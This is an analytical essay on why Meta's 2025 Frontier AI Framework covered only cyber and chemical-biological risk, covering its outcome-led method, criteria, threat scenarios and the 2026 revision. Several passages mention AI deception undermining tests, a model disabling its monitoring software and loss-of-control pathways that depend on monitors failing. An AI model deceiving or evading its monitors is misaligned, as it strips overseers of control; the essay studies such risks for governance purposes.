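# Why Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework covered only cyber and chemical-biological risk

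## The 2025 Framework and the commitment behind it

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out in advance what would make a model too dangerous to develop or release, and what it will do if it builds one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares several of these frameworks, lists features they share: thresholds of dangerous capability, tests of whether a model is approaching a threshold, tighter security and deployment safeguards as it does, and conditions under which the developer halts work. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama family of AI models, published its first such framework, the *Frontier AI Framework* (the 2025 Framework), on 3 February 2025. Its thresholds cover two kinds of catastrophe: cyberattacks, and attacks with chemical or biological weapons.

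### What the companies promised at Seoul

Meta wrote the framework to fulfil a voluntary commitment. On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to voluntary safety commitments, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each signatory to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. The UK government said in its press release that this summit would take place in early 2025, so Meta published close to the deadline.

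Each company's central promise was to set a threshold at which a severe risk from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models were to that threshold. The company would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold, and would not develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk that low. The signatories also agreed to explain how they set their thresholds, to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk, and to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.

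The thresholds have to cover "severe risks", but the text never names those risks. It mentions cybersecurity only as something for companies to invest in so that nobody steals their unreleased models, and "societal risks" only as a subject for research. It does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or loss of human control over AI. Signatories could also choose the type of threshold, basing it on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model.

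At the same summit, 27 nations separately agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of AI helping someone build biological or chemical weapons. The companies' own text includes nothing similar.

The wording Meta had signed therefore allowed a framework with two risk domains. Its closest thing to a constraint is the duty to explain how a company decided on its thresholds. It is arguable whether that duty covers risks for which a company sets no threshold, since the sentence is about the thresholds that exist.

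### Which models and which harms

Meta's announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, presented the 2025 Framework as the fulfilment of the Seoul commitment. Meta also reused some of the Seoul wording. The Framework's introduction applies the rules to Meta's forthcoming most advanced models, those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence, but its appendix includes only models that "exceed" those capabilities (Meta, 2025). If a developer slightly behind the leaders built a model that equalled the best available one, the rules would cover it under the introduction's definition but not under the appendix's.

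Meta later treated the narrower "exceed" wording as the definition it had been using, and quoted it in the change log of the successor document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, dated 7 April 2026 (the 2026 Framework). There it replaced the old definition with two criteria, one based on a model's capability in the covered risk domains and the other on the amount of computation used to train it. Some copies of the 2025 text are labelled "Version 1.1", but Meta lists only one version before April 2026 in the change log.

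The 2025 Framework covers only catastrophic harm that could follow directly from developing or releasing a frontier model. Meta called it one component of a wider AI governance programme and said it did not reflect all the risks the company assessed or all the tests it ran. Meta may therefore have assessed a risk that the document omits, but it had published no threshold for that risk and no promise to stop work or withhold a model because of it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) gives some idea of the other testing. It describes checking the Muse Spark model against long-standing policies on violence, child safety and criminal wrongdoing, as well as for catastrophic risks.

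### The vocabulary

Meta built the 2025 Framework by starting with the disasters it wanted to prevent and working back to the abilities a model would need to help cause them. Most of the Framework's technical terms name a stage in that chain.

A *risk domain* is a thematic group of harms, such as cybersecurity. Each domain contains *catastrophic outcomes*, which are large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harms. One of Meta's is a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice. A *threat scenario* describes how someone could use an AI model to cause such an outcome. Here, an attacker has the model run the whole operation, from getting into the network to finding and stealing sensitive data, either quickly or for much less than the same service costs on the black market. An *enabling capability* is something the model must be able to do for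 the scenario to succeed. Meta's example here is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. In these exercises, hackers exploit a flaw to find a hidden string of text.

Each of the two domains has three catastrophic outcomes. In cybersecurity, the other two are the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them, and widespread economic damage from fraud and scams run at scale. The chemical and biological outcomes are

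- the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill;
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled groups;
- the development by highly skilled groups of high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities.

*Threat modelling* means finding the routes to these outcomes, for example in a workshop where biosecurity experts ask which steps in making a weapon currently stop amateurs. Meta's 2025 definition presupposes a human, because it covers how "threat actors" could use a model. An AI system that caused a catastrophe with nobody directing it would have no obvious place in such an exercise. In the 2026 Framework, Meta reworded the definition to cover how a model could contribute to an outcome, and included human actors only for the scenarios that involve them.

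*Uplift* is how much better people can do a task with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it with an uplift study. They might give one group of volunteers the model and a control group only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, then compare how many in each group can correctly plan a difficult laboratory procedure.

Meta reserved its highest risk level for a model that *uniquely enables* a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. This is a stricter standard than uplift. If a small group of amateurs could follow the same weapons protocol using a rival company's chatbot, Meta's model does not uniquely enable the scenario, however much it helps.

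A *mitigation* is a measure that lowers a model's risk. Meta's examples include further training (which can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests), filters against misuse, blocks on access from certain places, and staged release. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after mitigation, such as the chance that a determined user gets around the refusals.

An *open-weight release* means publishing a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, as Meta did with Llama. The 2025 Framework counts this as "full release", which it distinguishes from limited release to trusted partners and closed deployment inside Meta or its products.

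### Three risk levels

Meta sorted models into three levels according to how far they would help someone carry out a threat scenario.

| Level | Test | Access to the model | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and mitigations cannot remove that risk in the planned deployment | A small number of experts | Stop development |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | A core research team | Do not release; apply mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate |
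| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on the release strategy | Release, with mitigations that depend on test results |

A critical rating could be revised. Each threat scenario describes one essential part of the route to a catastrophe, so a model might enable the scenario while other obstacles still stand in the way. Meta would pause development, try to reduce the risk, and run a new threat modelling exercise to look for such obstacles. If it found any, it would add scenarios about them to the framework and test the model again, which could lower the rating to high. If it found none, development would stay paused until Meta had identified adequate mitigations.

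The framework does not make clear what counts as release for a high-risk model. Its appendix lists closed deployment, where a model runs only inside Meta or its products, as a form of release, but elsewhere Meta wrote only that it would not release a high-risk model externally.

The framework set no numerical threshold between high and moderate risk because, Meta said, the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to measure uplift definitively. Experts, including some from outside Meta where appropriate, would judge whether uplift was significant, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. For any model below the critical level, Meta would also weigh the expected benefits when deciding how to develop and release it.

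### Four missing domains

All three risk levels depend on threat scenarios, and every scenario in the 2025 Framework concerns cybersecurity or chemical and biological risk. Ability in any other area therefore could not, by itself, raise a model above moderate. A model that could do the work of an AI research laboratory unaided, but was of no special use to hackers or weapon-makers, would qualify for release under these rules. The published thresholds would not have required Meta to hold it back, though Meta could have done so by adding a new outcome to the framework, which the text allows, or through some other internal process.

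Four risks that often figure in discussions of frontier AI have no domain in the document.

- Autonomous AI: systems that pursue goals with little or no human direction. The extreme case is *loss of control*, in which people cannot direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. A model that disabled the software monitoring it would be a step in that direction.
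- *AI research automation*: AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, which could speed up AI progress itself. An example is a model that designs and runs the experiments needed to train its successor.
- Persuasion: the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for instance in a covert campaign before an election.
- Nuclear weapons: help from a model in building or obtaining one.

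Some of these appear in the text, though nuclear weapons have no role in it. Meta said that deception by a model could make test results unreliable. It listed automated AI research and development among the capabilities worth accounting for in tests because they might make a model easier to enhance. The cyber scenarios include autonomous operation, and the scam scenario includes grooming victims, which is a kind of persuasion.

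In these passages, Meta never discussed one of the four as a possible risk domain and explained why it left that risk out. It gave only a general explanation. It set four criteria that a catastrophic outcome had to meet, and wrote that it would concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present. It did not identify those risks. Any account of why a particular risk is missing is therefore partly inferred, and some accounts require more inference than others.

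Meta published the 2025 Framework on 3 February 2025 and replaced it with the 2026 Framework (version 2) of 7 April 2026. The new version added loss of control as a third domain. It also changed the main test from whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario to whether it would *substantially contribute* to one, meaning that it would be a material factor. A model that removed one of an attacker's main bottlenecks might meet this test. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) still applied version 2 in July. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that the model card for Muse Wonder covered the same three domains. No later revision was known as of December 2026.

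## How Meta got from catastrophic outcomes to two risk domains

Meta first chose six catastrophic outcomes, then grouped them into two domains, "cybersecurity" and "chemical and biological". A domain could enter the 2025 Framework only if Meta could name at least one outcome within it that met four criteria. The number of domains therefore depends on how Meta found outcomes and how strictly it screened them. Meta published the procedure, the criteria and the six outcomes that passed, but did not say which candidates it had considered and rejected.

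### From a disaster to a test

Meta called its method "outcomes-led". The steps run as follows, with the outcome about software flaws as the example.

1. Name a catastrophic outcome. Here, an AI model finds critical flaws in popular software and exploits them before defenders can patch them.
2. Map the causal pathways that could lead to it, by threat modelling.
3. Write at least one threat scenario along a pathway. In this one, the model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, and does so quickly or for much less than the black-market price.
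4. List the enabling capabilities. The example Meta gives is reliably finding and exploiting weaknesses in complex, real-world code.
5. Test whether the model has those capabilities to a sufficient degree.
6. If it has all of them, test whether it would enable someone to carry out the scenario.

Meta called step 5 an "absence validation test". The company runs it on an early checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and typically repeats it near the end of training. If the model lacks an ability that the scenario requires, it cannot enable the scenario, so the team continues training and monitoring it. If the model has every required ability, it may still be unable to enable the scenario. For example, a model that solves hacking puzzles may fail against a defended network. Testers therefore move to step 6, where they try to give the model the tools that a real attacker might add,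 and may take into account obstacles such as cost, restricted materials or laboratory access.

The 2025 Framework set no pass mark for the screen and, as with uplift, left the judgement to experts. The 2026 Framework gave an example of a numerical threshold for two of the cyber outcomes. If a model has ten attempts at each simple capture-the-flag challenge and scores below 75% in every category, it stays at "moderate or lower" risk and does not need more realistic testing.

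### Starting from a capability

Other developers base their thresholds on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, distinguishes two kinds of threshold in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Capability thresholds identify specific abilities that could create unacceptable risk without safeguards, while outcome-based thresholds define threat scenarios.

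The April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have strong security controls, and must add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. (OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).) Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that pairs each "capability or usage threshold" with the protections Anthropic thinks it calls for. The first row, on helping people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons, is close to both OpenAI's threshold and one of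 Meta's outcomes.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without a human directing each step. That finding was enough to require stronger safeguards. Under Meta's 2025 rules, similar evidence would have taken a model through the screen and partway into step 6, but Meta would still have had to decide whether the threat scenario would occur without that particular model before giving it the top rating.

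In other respects the two approaches are closer than their names suggest. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 4 February 2025, published a day after Meta's, sets capability thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. The 2026 version does the same, defining each threshold as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause the harm. Google thus also reasons backwards from a disaster, but its thresholds describe the capability rather than the disaster. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), most developers do some form of threat modelling that traces pathways from models to severe outcomes. The Forum adds that analysts can start from either end and that effective threat modelling usually combines the two.

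Still, starting from outcomes rather than capabilities can affect what gets onto the list. Some capabilities contribute to many catastrophes without being catastrophes themselves. A company that lists capabilities can add one of these directly, but a company that lists outcomes has to name the catastrophe first. Meta's 2025 framework accordingly treats automated AI research as something that might strengthen a model's other capabilities. Meta preferred outcomes partly because they change more slowly than capabilities do.

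### The four criteria

Meta wrote that it sought to consider risks that met all four of these criteria:

- **Plausible.** Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define one or more "simulatable" threat scenarios along it.
- **Catastrophic.** The harmful effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new.** Nobody can currently bring about the outcome "as described" with existing tools and resources. The description includes the scale of the harm, who causes it and what it costs them.
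- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome has occurred, people feel its catastrophic effects immediately, or the effects are inevitable because no feasible measures could remedy them.

A risk must meet all four criteria to be included, so one that is catastrophic, new and irreversible is still excluded if nobody can devise a scenario to simulate.

Meta's definition of "plausible" concerns whether testers can trace and simulate a route to an outcome, not how likely the outcome is, as in ordinary use. Meta said this criterion keeps the framework implementable and led by evidence. A harm can therefore fail this criterion because the science of testing is immature, however probable the harm is. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes four similar features of the risks that suit these frameworks, but its version of this one, "credibility", requires only a credible pathway to extreme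 harm. The Forum notes that an unlikely risk can still be credible.

OpenAI adapted the criteria two months later, noting that Meta's framework had partly informed its own. It split Meta's first criterion into "plausible", which covers the causal pathway, and "measurable", which covers whether tests can track the danger. Using the resulting five criteria, OpenAI arrived at three categories of risk: the two on Meta's list and AI self-improvement. Because the two companies got different lists from nearly the same criteria, the choice of risks depends heavily on how each company interprets the criteria.

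### Six outcomes and eight scenarios

The table shows what Meta published in 2025. Meta withheld the individual steps within each scenario and the full lists of capabilities, saying it wanted to better understand how to balance transparency and security. It also said the outcomes did not reflect what its models could do at the time.

| Outcome | Threat scenario | Example enabling capabilities |
|---|---|---|
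| Cyber 1: automated end-to-end break-in to a corporate-scale environment with best-practice protection, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication | The model automates a whole operation, such as ransom or the theft of a company's critical intellectual property. It gets into the network, raises its access rights, moves between machines, and finds and removes data, quickly and/or for much less than black-market services cost | Reliably completing complex capture-the-flag challenges at the level of a professional |
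| Cyber 2: automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them | The model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert human teams a month or more on average, quickly and/or for much less than black-market services cost | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real-world code |
| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations through long-form fraud and scams at scale | The model automates scams end to end, including grooming victims, evading countermeasures, coordinating across platforms and moving money, for much less than black-market services cost | Using websites and software tools; planning and completing long, multi-step tasks autonomously |
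| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to actors of low and moderate skill | (a) Small cells gain enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Graduate-level biology, biochemistry and chemistry; PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality; summarising technical material for non-experts |
| | (b) Small cells can consistently carry out complex biological laboratory protocols | Reproducing complete protocols for complex experiments; interpreting images or datasets |
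| CB 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled actors | (a) A well-resourced group can obtain a high-impact agent and scale up its production | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality |
| | (b) A well-resourced group can improve a medium-impact agent until it matches a high-impact one | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality; use of biological design tools |
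| CB 3: development of high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities by highly skilled actors | A group with extensive resources can meaningfully speed up the development of a new agent with significant new capabilities | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality; use of biological design tools |

Meta graded the chemical and biological outcomes by the skill of the people involved and the severity of the weapon, and the two rise together. No separate outcome covers amateurs making a high-impact weapon, presumably because Meta thought a model that enabled this would already have triggered one of the others. Chemical weapons appear only in CB 1.

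The cyber outcomes have no such grading and don't specify the attacker's skill. Their scenarios rely instead on automation, price and, for Cyber 1 and Cyber 2, speed.

### Testing the scam outcome

Cyber 3 is the least like the other five outcomes, and it shows how much the criteria leave to judgment. Meta's example is "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends a stranger online over weeks or months and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. In Meta's scenario, an AI model runs the whole scheme.

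The outcome is clearly plausible in Meta's sense. The pathway is easy to describe because criminals already follow it. Testers can simulate parts of it by having a model groom a volunteer playing a victim, manage a set of test accounts, or move dummy funds.

Whether "widespread economic damage" from automated scams is catastrophic depends on a threshold that Meta did not give. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Frontier Model Forum puts large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars. It also cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it costs tens of billions of pounds or kills more than 1,000 people. A wave of scams that cost victims $50 billion would therefore be catastrophic by the Forum's threshold but not by OpenAI's. The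 damage would also be made up of many separate losses, each of which might devastate one household while the wider economy kept functioning. Meta's phrase "widespread economic damage" sounds milder than the "devastating" effects its criterion requires, though a large enough total could satisfy both.

It is harder to say what would be net new about the outcome in Cyber 3. Meta's scenario compares the model's costs with those of scam services on the black market, which implies that people already run scams. The 2026 Framework also compares AI-run scams with "current manual or semi-automated operations". So the outcome can only be net new because of its scale, actor or cost, which are the qualifiers in the criterion. Cyber 3 does not name an actor, so the actor cannot be what is new. The scale might be, but Meta's only measures of it are "widespread" and "scaled", and existing scams could arguably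 meet both.

That leaves cost, which the framework handles loosely. The criterion applies to the outcome "as described", but the description of Cyber 3 mentions no cost; only its threat scenario does. The other two cyber outcomes include the word "automated", so each describes something new even without a threat scenario. Without its scenario, Cyber 3 describes something that fraudsters may already be causing.

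The best defence of Meta's choice is that lowering the cost of a harm can increase its scale. Grooming a victim takes many hours of human work, which limits how many people a gang can target. If software did that work for a fraction of the price, the gang could approach far more people, and the damage might grow until something else, such as the difficulty of laundering the money, limited it. On this argument, the extra damage counts as net new. The argument is reasonable, but it means that almost any existing harm, including a covert influence campaign, becomes net new if a model can do it much more cheaply. How strict the criterion is also depends on whether "existing tools" include other companies' AI models, which is a separate dispute.

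Of the criteria, the scam outcome fits the fourth worst. An individual victim may lose their savings in a single transfer, but the catastrophe is the widespread damage, which builds up one victim at a time over months or years. Meta could reply that the criterion applies only "once realized", and that people are already feeling the damage by the time it is widespread. But that is true of every slow harm once it becomes large, so that reading would make the criterion exclude almost nothing.

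Meta could instead argue that the damage from scams is irremediable, but banks can stop payments, platforms can close accounts and police can sometimes recover money. Meta evidently expected scammers to face countermeasures, because its scenario includes evading them. A fully automated operation might overwhelm those countermeasures, though Meta did not make that case. In 2026 Meta explained that some catastrophic harms may fail the criteria because they unfold gradually or people can partly remedy them, and that its other processes deal with those harms. Scams fit this description well, yet Meta kept them in the framework.

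On a strict reading of the criteria, then, Meta should probably have excluded Cyber 3. Removing it would have left five outcomes and the same two domains, so it does not explain the length of the list. Its inclusion does suggest that Meta used the criteria more as a guide to judgement than as a mechanical filter. Anyone who argues that the criteria ruled out some other risk has to explain why they did not also rule out Cyber 3. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and may have known more about scams than about other gradual harms, but it did not give that as a reason.

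### Is a scenario sufficient or essential?

A separate problem is that the 2025 text describes threat scenarios in two ways, which affects what Meta can conclude when a model fails a test. In one passage, they are "potentially sufficient" to produce the catastrophic outcome. In another, each describes "an essential part" of the pathway. From the second description, Meta concluded that if a model cannot uniquely enable the scenario, nobody can use that model to bring about the outcome, because an essential part of the pathway remains a barrier.

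If a step is sufficient, completing it produces the outcome, but the outcome might still come about in some other way if the step fails. If a step is essential, failing at it rules the outcome out, but completing it removes only one obstacle. When Meta clears a model for failing to execute a scenario, it relies on that scenario being essential. It also treats scenarios as essential when a model succeeds, since it warns that executing a scenario does not necessarily make the catastrophe achievable and then looks for further obstacles.

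The word "potentially" allows a compromise in which a scenario is one step on a route that leads to the outcome if every other step also happens. This reading is coherent, but it makes the step essential only to that route.

Suppose there are two ways to reach an outcome. One requires steps A and B, and the other requires steps C and D. A model that cannot help with A cannot provide the whole first route, but it might still provide the second. To rule out the outcome, testers must know all the routes. They must then find a step on each route that the model cannot help with, such as A and C, or one such step that all the routes share.

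Meta's table gives two routes to the outcome it labels CB 2. A group can obtain a high-impact agent and produce it in quantity, or it can improve a medium-impact agent until it is equally dangerous. Either route is enough, so neither scenario is essential to the outcome. A model that failed the tests for both might still help a group through a third route. One of the two scenarios under CB 1 is also not essential. It concerns only biological laboratory work, but CB 1 covers chemical weapons too, and someone making a chemical weapon could skip that work.

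Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 largely avoid the problem because their scenarios nearly repeat their outcomes. If the outcome is a break-in automated from start to finish, then automating the whole break-in is both sufficient and essential. But this defines the disaster narrowly. If a skilled human gang used a model for the hardest third of an attack, the result would not match the outcome Meta described, even if the victim suffered just as much.

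Cyber 3's outcome, widespread damage from scams, is broader than its scenario, in which a model runs the scams end to end. If a model could groom thousands of victims at once but could not move money without help, a gang could still cause the outcome by using it for the grooming and hiring people to handle the payments. By Meta's reasoning, nobody could use that model to cause the outcome, because it cannot carry out the whole scenario.

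The "high" risk level is a partial safeguard, because it bars the external release of a model that gives significant uplift towards a scenario. It would probably block the external release of the grooming model. It would help less with a route that Meta had not listed, because Meta defined uplift in relation to its listed scenarios.

Even on a single route, the claim that nobody could use the model to cause the disaster is too strong, because a step stops only people who have no other way past it. A group could get help with A from a specialist or another company's AI, and use Meta's model for B. In 2026 Meta said it may explore how risks arise when people divide a task among several models.

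The 2025 procedure also requires Meta to look for remaining obstacles that could lower a model's rating if the model enables a scenario, but it doesn't require Meta to look for other routes if the model fails. Meta did promise to hold threat-modelling exercises periodically, and before building a model that it expected to go significantly beyond the frontier. Those exercises could reveal new routes, but the test result that Meta uses to clear a model doesn't trigger them.

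Meta rewrote this reasoning in the 2026 Framework. It still calls the scenarios "potentially sufficient", but no longer calls them an essential part of the pathway or claims that failing one rules out the catastrophe. Meta now aims for the scenarios to simulate "end-to-end pathways" to the outcome. In a new footnote, it concedes that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

Some of the scenarios changed in ways that support the concern about missing routes. Meta replaced the scenario about biological laboratory protocols with one in which small cells of attackers make otherwise low-impact attacks more damaging, and it extended CB 2 to chemical weapons. The scam scenario no longer requires full automation and now joins victim targeting, messaging, grooming, money movement and the other stages with "and/or". Meta tests whether a model could remove one of the scammers' largest bottlenecks,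 so the imaginary grooming model would now clearly be in scope.

For the new loss-of-control domain, Meta looked for steps shared by many pathways, and said its research had found that many require the same few control mechanisms to fail, such as people's ability to monitor an AI system while it operates. Showing that a model cannot defeat a mechanism most pathways depend on therefore rules out much more than showing that it cannot complete a single pathway. It still doesn't rule out loss of control entirely, because some pathways may not depend on that mechanism.

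The screening test still relies on the old assumption. Meta still defines enabling capabilities as "essential", and its example screen for Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 still consists of capture-the-flag challenges. But its new list of Cyber 1 capabilities includes writing highly targeted phishing messages on a massive scale, which requires no skill at exploiting software. A model that is excellent at phishing but poor at capture-the-flag would be rated "moderate or lower" on that screen, and Meta would not be required to run the more realistic cyber tests.

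## Meta's case for a short list

The 2025 Framework gives reasons in several passages, mostly to defend starting from outcomes, but Meta never combined them into one argument for having only two risk domains. Together they make a serious case that a rule that can force a company to stop work on a model should cover only disasters that testers can describe precisely and check for, and that the company can deal with everything else by more flexible means.

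Meta had already limited releases for reasons other than cyberattacks or weapons. In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, was seeking comments on open-weight models, and Meta (2024) responded with examples of research it had held back. It had published only a demo and a paper for Audiobox, a model that generates audio, because people might use it to impersonate voices. It had also chosen not to publish a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. A risk could therefore be missing from Meta's later list and still affect what it released.

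### Outcomes last longer than capabilities

A threshold is of little use if a company must rewrite it whenever models improve. Capabilities change with the technology, but the outcomes people want to prevent "tend to be more enduring", as Meta put it. Meta concluded that thresholds tied to outcomes would be precise and "somewhat durable".

The 2026 revision offers modest evidence that "somewhat durable" was about the right description of the outcomes. All six were still recognisable after fourteen months, while Meta had replaced its one example of a capability needed for corporate break-ins with four others, including writing malware that evades detection. But Meta had also reworded all three cyber outcomes to require large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

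This is a good reason to write the list in terms of outcomes, but it does not limit how many outcomes the list can include. Meta said in 2025 that it might add outcomes, even in entirely new domains.

### A dual-use capability is not itself a danger

Meta next argues that the same capability can do good or harm. Whether it does harm also depends on who uses it, what else they have and what defences they face. The capability alone is therefore poor evidence of danger, and a company that treats it as sufficient evidence will hold back useful models without improving safety. Meta said its approach avoided "over-ascribing risk".

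Meta's NTIA submission uses phishing as an example. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, but Meta argued that this does not necessarily increase the risk, because criminals could already write such emails and the damage happens only when someone acts on one. The same models are good at detecting phishing. The example is weaker now that Meta's own list of enabling capabilities for cyberattacks includes mass phishing, but it is still true that a harmful capability does not necessarily add risk.

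The Frontier Model Forum also regards dual use as a basic difficulty, noting that the biological skills that help with drug discovery could make weapons easier to develop. The dual-use argument is perhaps strongest for autonomy. Companies want to sell AI agents that complete long tasks with little supervision, and a threshold based on that ability alone would cover nearly every good agent.

But biology and coding are also dual-use, and Meta covered them by describing specific disasters they might lead to. The argument therefore supports using thresholds based on specific disasters in every domain, but it does not justify leaving a domain out. In 2026 Meta dropped the sentence about over-ascribing risk but applied the same reasoning to its new loss-of-control domain, writing that a model's theoretical ability to contribute to a scenario does not show that it is likely to do so. It added tests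 of *propensity*, meaning how a model tends to behave, alongside tests of what it can do.

### A rule that stops development needs a test

Meta wanted its decisions to be "evidence-led", which is why it required scenarios that testers can simulate. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A critical rating obliges Meta to stop developing a model.
2. A decision that costly should rest on evidence about the model in question, and not on general expectations about AI.
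3. To get that evidence before a disaster happens, testers must simulate part of the route to it.
4. An outcome with no scenario that testers can simulate should therefore have no threshold.

The argument is persuasive because of its second step, which is only implicit in Meta's text. If nobody can test for a danger, nobody can show that a model has crossed a threshold for it. The threshold may then never take effect, or managers may apply it on instinct and halt a harmless model. Meta held a similar view well before it published the framework. In 2024 it urged the US government to standardise threat models and tests, so that developers could measure risk consistently and set common thresholds.

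The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that concrete triggers help companies avoid investing in safeguards too early or applying them too late.

However, "simulatable" is a matter of degree. Even in the two domains it covered, Meta relied on expert judgement instead of numerical thresholds. Meta would need a further reason to think experts could judge how much a model helps weapon-makers but not, say, how well it can automate AI research.

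### When experts disagree

Just before introducing its criteria, Meta noted "quite considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how AI capabilities would develop and when. It did not say what it concluded from this, but it probably reasoned that a list based on forecasts would mean siding with one group of experts. Trusting the most worried experts might lead it to stop useful work because of dangers that were decades away, while trusting the sceptics might lead it to miss dangers that were close. Tests on an actual model let people with different forecasts agree on what to do about that model.

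That is a sound reason to make decisions depend on evidence, but a weaker reason to omit a risk. Suppose one researcher expects AI to automate AI research within two years and another expects it to take twenty. Both can accept a rule about what Meta should do once a model can do that work, provided someone can test whether it can. The Frontier Model Forum considers this "if-then" structure particularly valuable for risks that have not yet materialised. In 2026, Meta kept the sentence about disagreement word for word in the same document that added loss of control as a risk.

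### Urgent risks and theoretical ones

Meta's most direct argument for a short list is that designing good tests takes time and specialists, and effort used on one risk is unavailable for another. It therefore wanted to concentrate on cyber and chemical-biological risks, which it called "the most urgent", rather than on "theoretical risks" that the technology it was building might not present.

The Frontier Model Forum supports the general principle. It says that ranking risks by severity and scale helps organisations allocate resources in proportion, and it warns developers against becoming "overly speculative". But it also says that the potential for catastrophe can justify including low-probability scenarios.

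The argument is stronger the more the domains compete for the same people. A biosecurity specialist who designs laboratory tests would probably not otherwise study whether models deceive their monitors. The two teams would still compete for computing power, engineers and senior managers' attention, so an extra domain would take something from the existing ones, but not necessarily much. In 2026 Meta removed the reference to theoretical risks and said instead that its approach would direct effort to the highest priorities while also allowing it to evaluate "less substantiated risks". It described several of these but did not give them binding thresholds.

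### What Meta's leaders said

Meta did not name its "theoretical risks", but Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, had dismissed the fear that people would accidentally create a superintelligent AI and lose control of it. At a company event in June 2023, he called the scenario "just preposterous" because people would not give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in virtual environments (Fortune, 2023).

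LeCun gave fuller reasons to TIME in January 2024. He argued that large language models could not really reason, or plan anything beyond what their training covered, and so were not a path to human-level intelligence. He also argued that greater intelligence would not make a machine want power. In his view, humans have a drive to dominate because they evolved as a social species, and the people who set the goals of AI systems have no reason to build that drive in. He expected progress to be gradual, with developers adding safeguards as they went.

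That May, a departing OpenAI researcher called for work on controlling AI much smarter than humans. LeCun replied that people first needed a hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported.

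LeCun was more open to concerns about misuse. He told TIME that current models did not make biological weapons easier to develop, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, but he called future systems "a different story". He said society would have to weigh their risks against their benefits, and he favoured releasing them widely so that defenders could stay ahead. The 2025 Framework is similar in that it covers only misuse, and the Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* objected to its omission of other risks. Meta's reference to the technology it was "actually building" also resembles LeCun's view that language models lacked the necessary abilities.

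This resemblance does not show that LeCun's opinions determined the list. Meta never adopted his claim that loss of control was preposterous, and its criteria would exclude even a possible disaster if testers could not simulate it. The company also did not always follow him. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made "artificial general intelligence" a central goal in January 2024, LeCun said that he hated the term but had lost that battle.

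Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, took a different tone. She held the post until May 2025, according to University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*, so she was still there when Meta published the framework. In a 2024 interview for Washington AI Network's *Ep. 16*, she said AI agents raised "huge amounts of challenges", some technical and some about acting responsibly, such as deciding which actions people want agents to take. She did not raise or dismiss loss of control. She thought releasing models openly would bring people with different views into the debate about safeguards.

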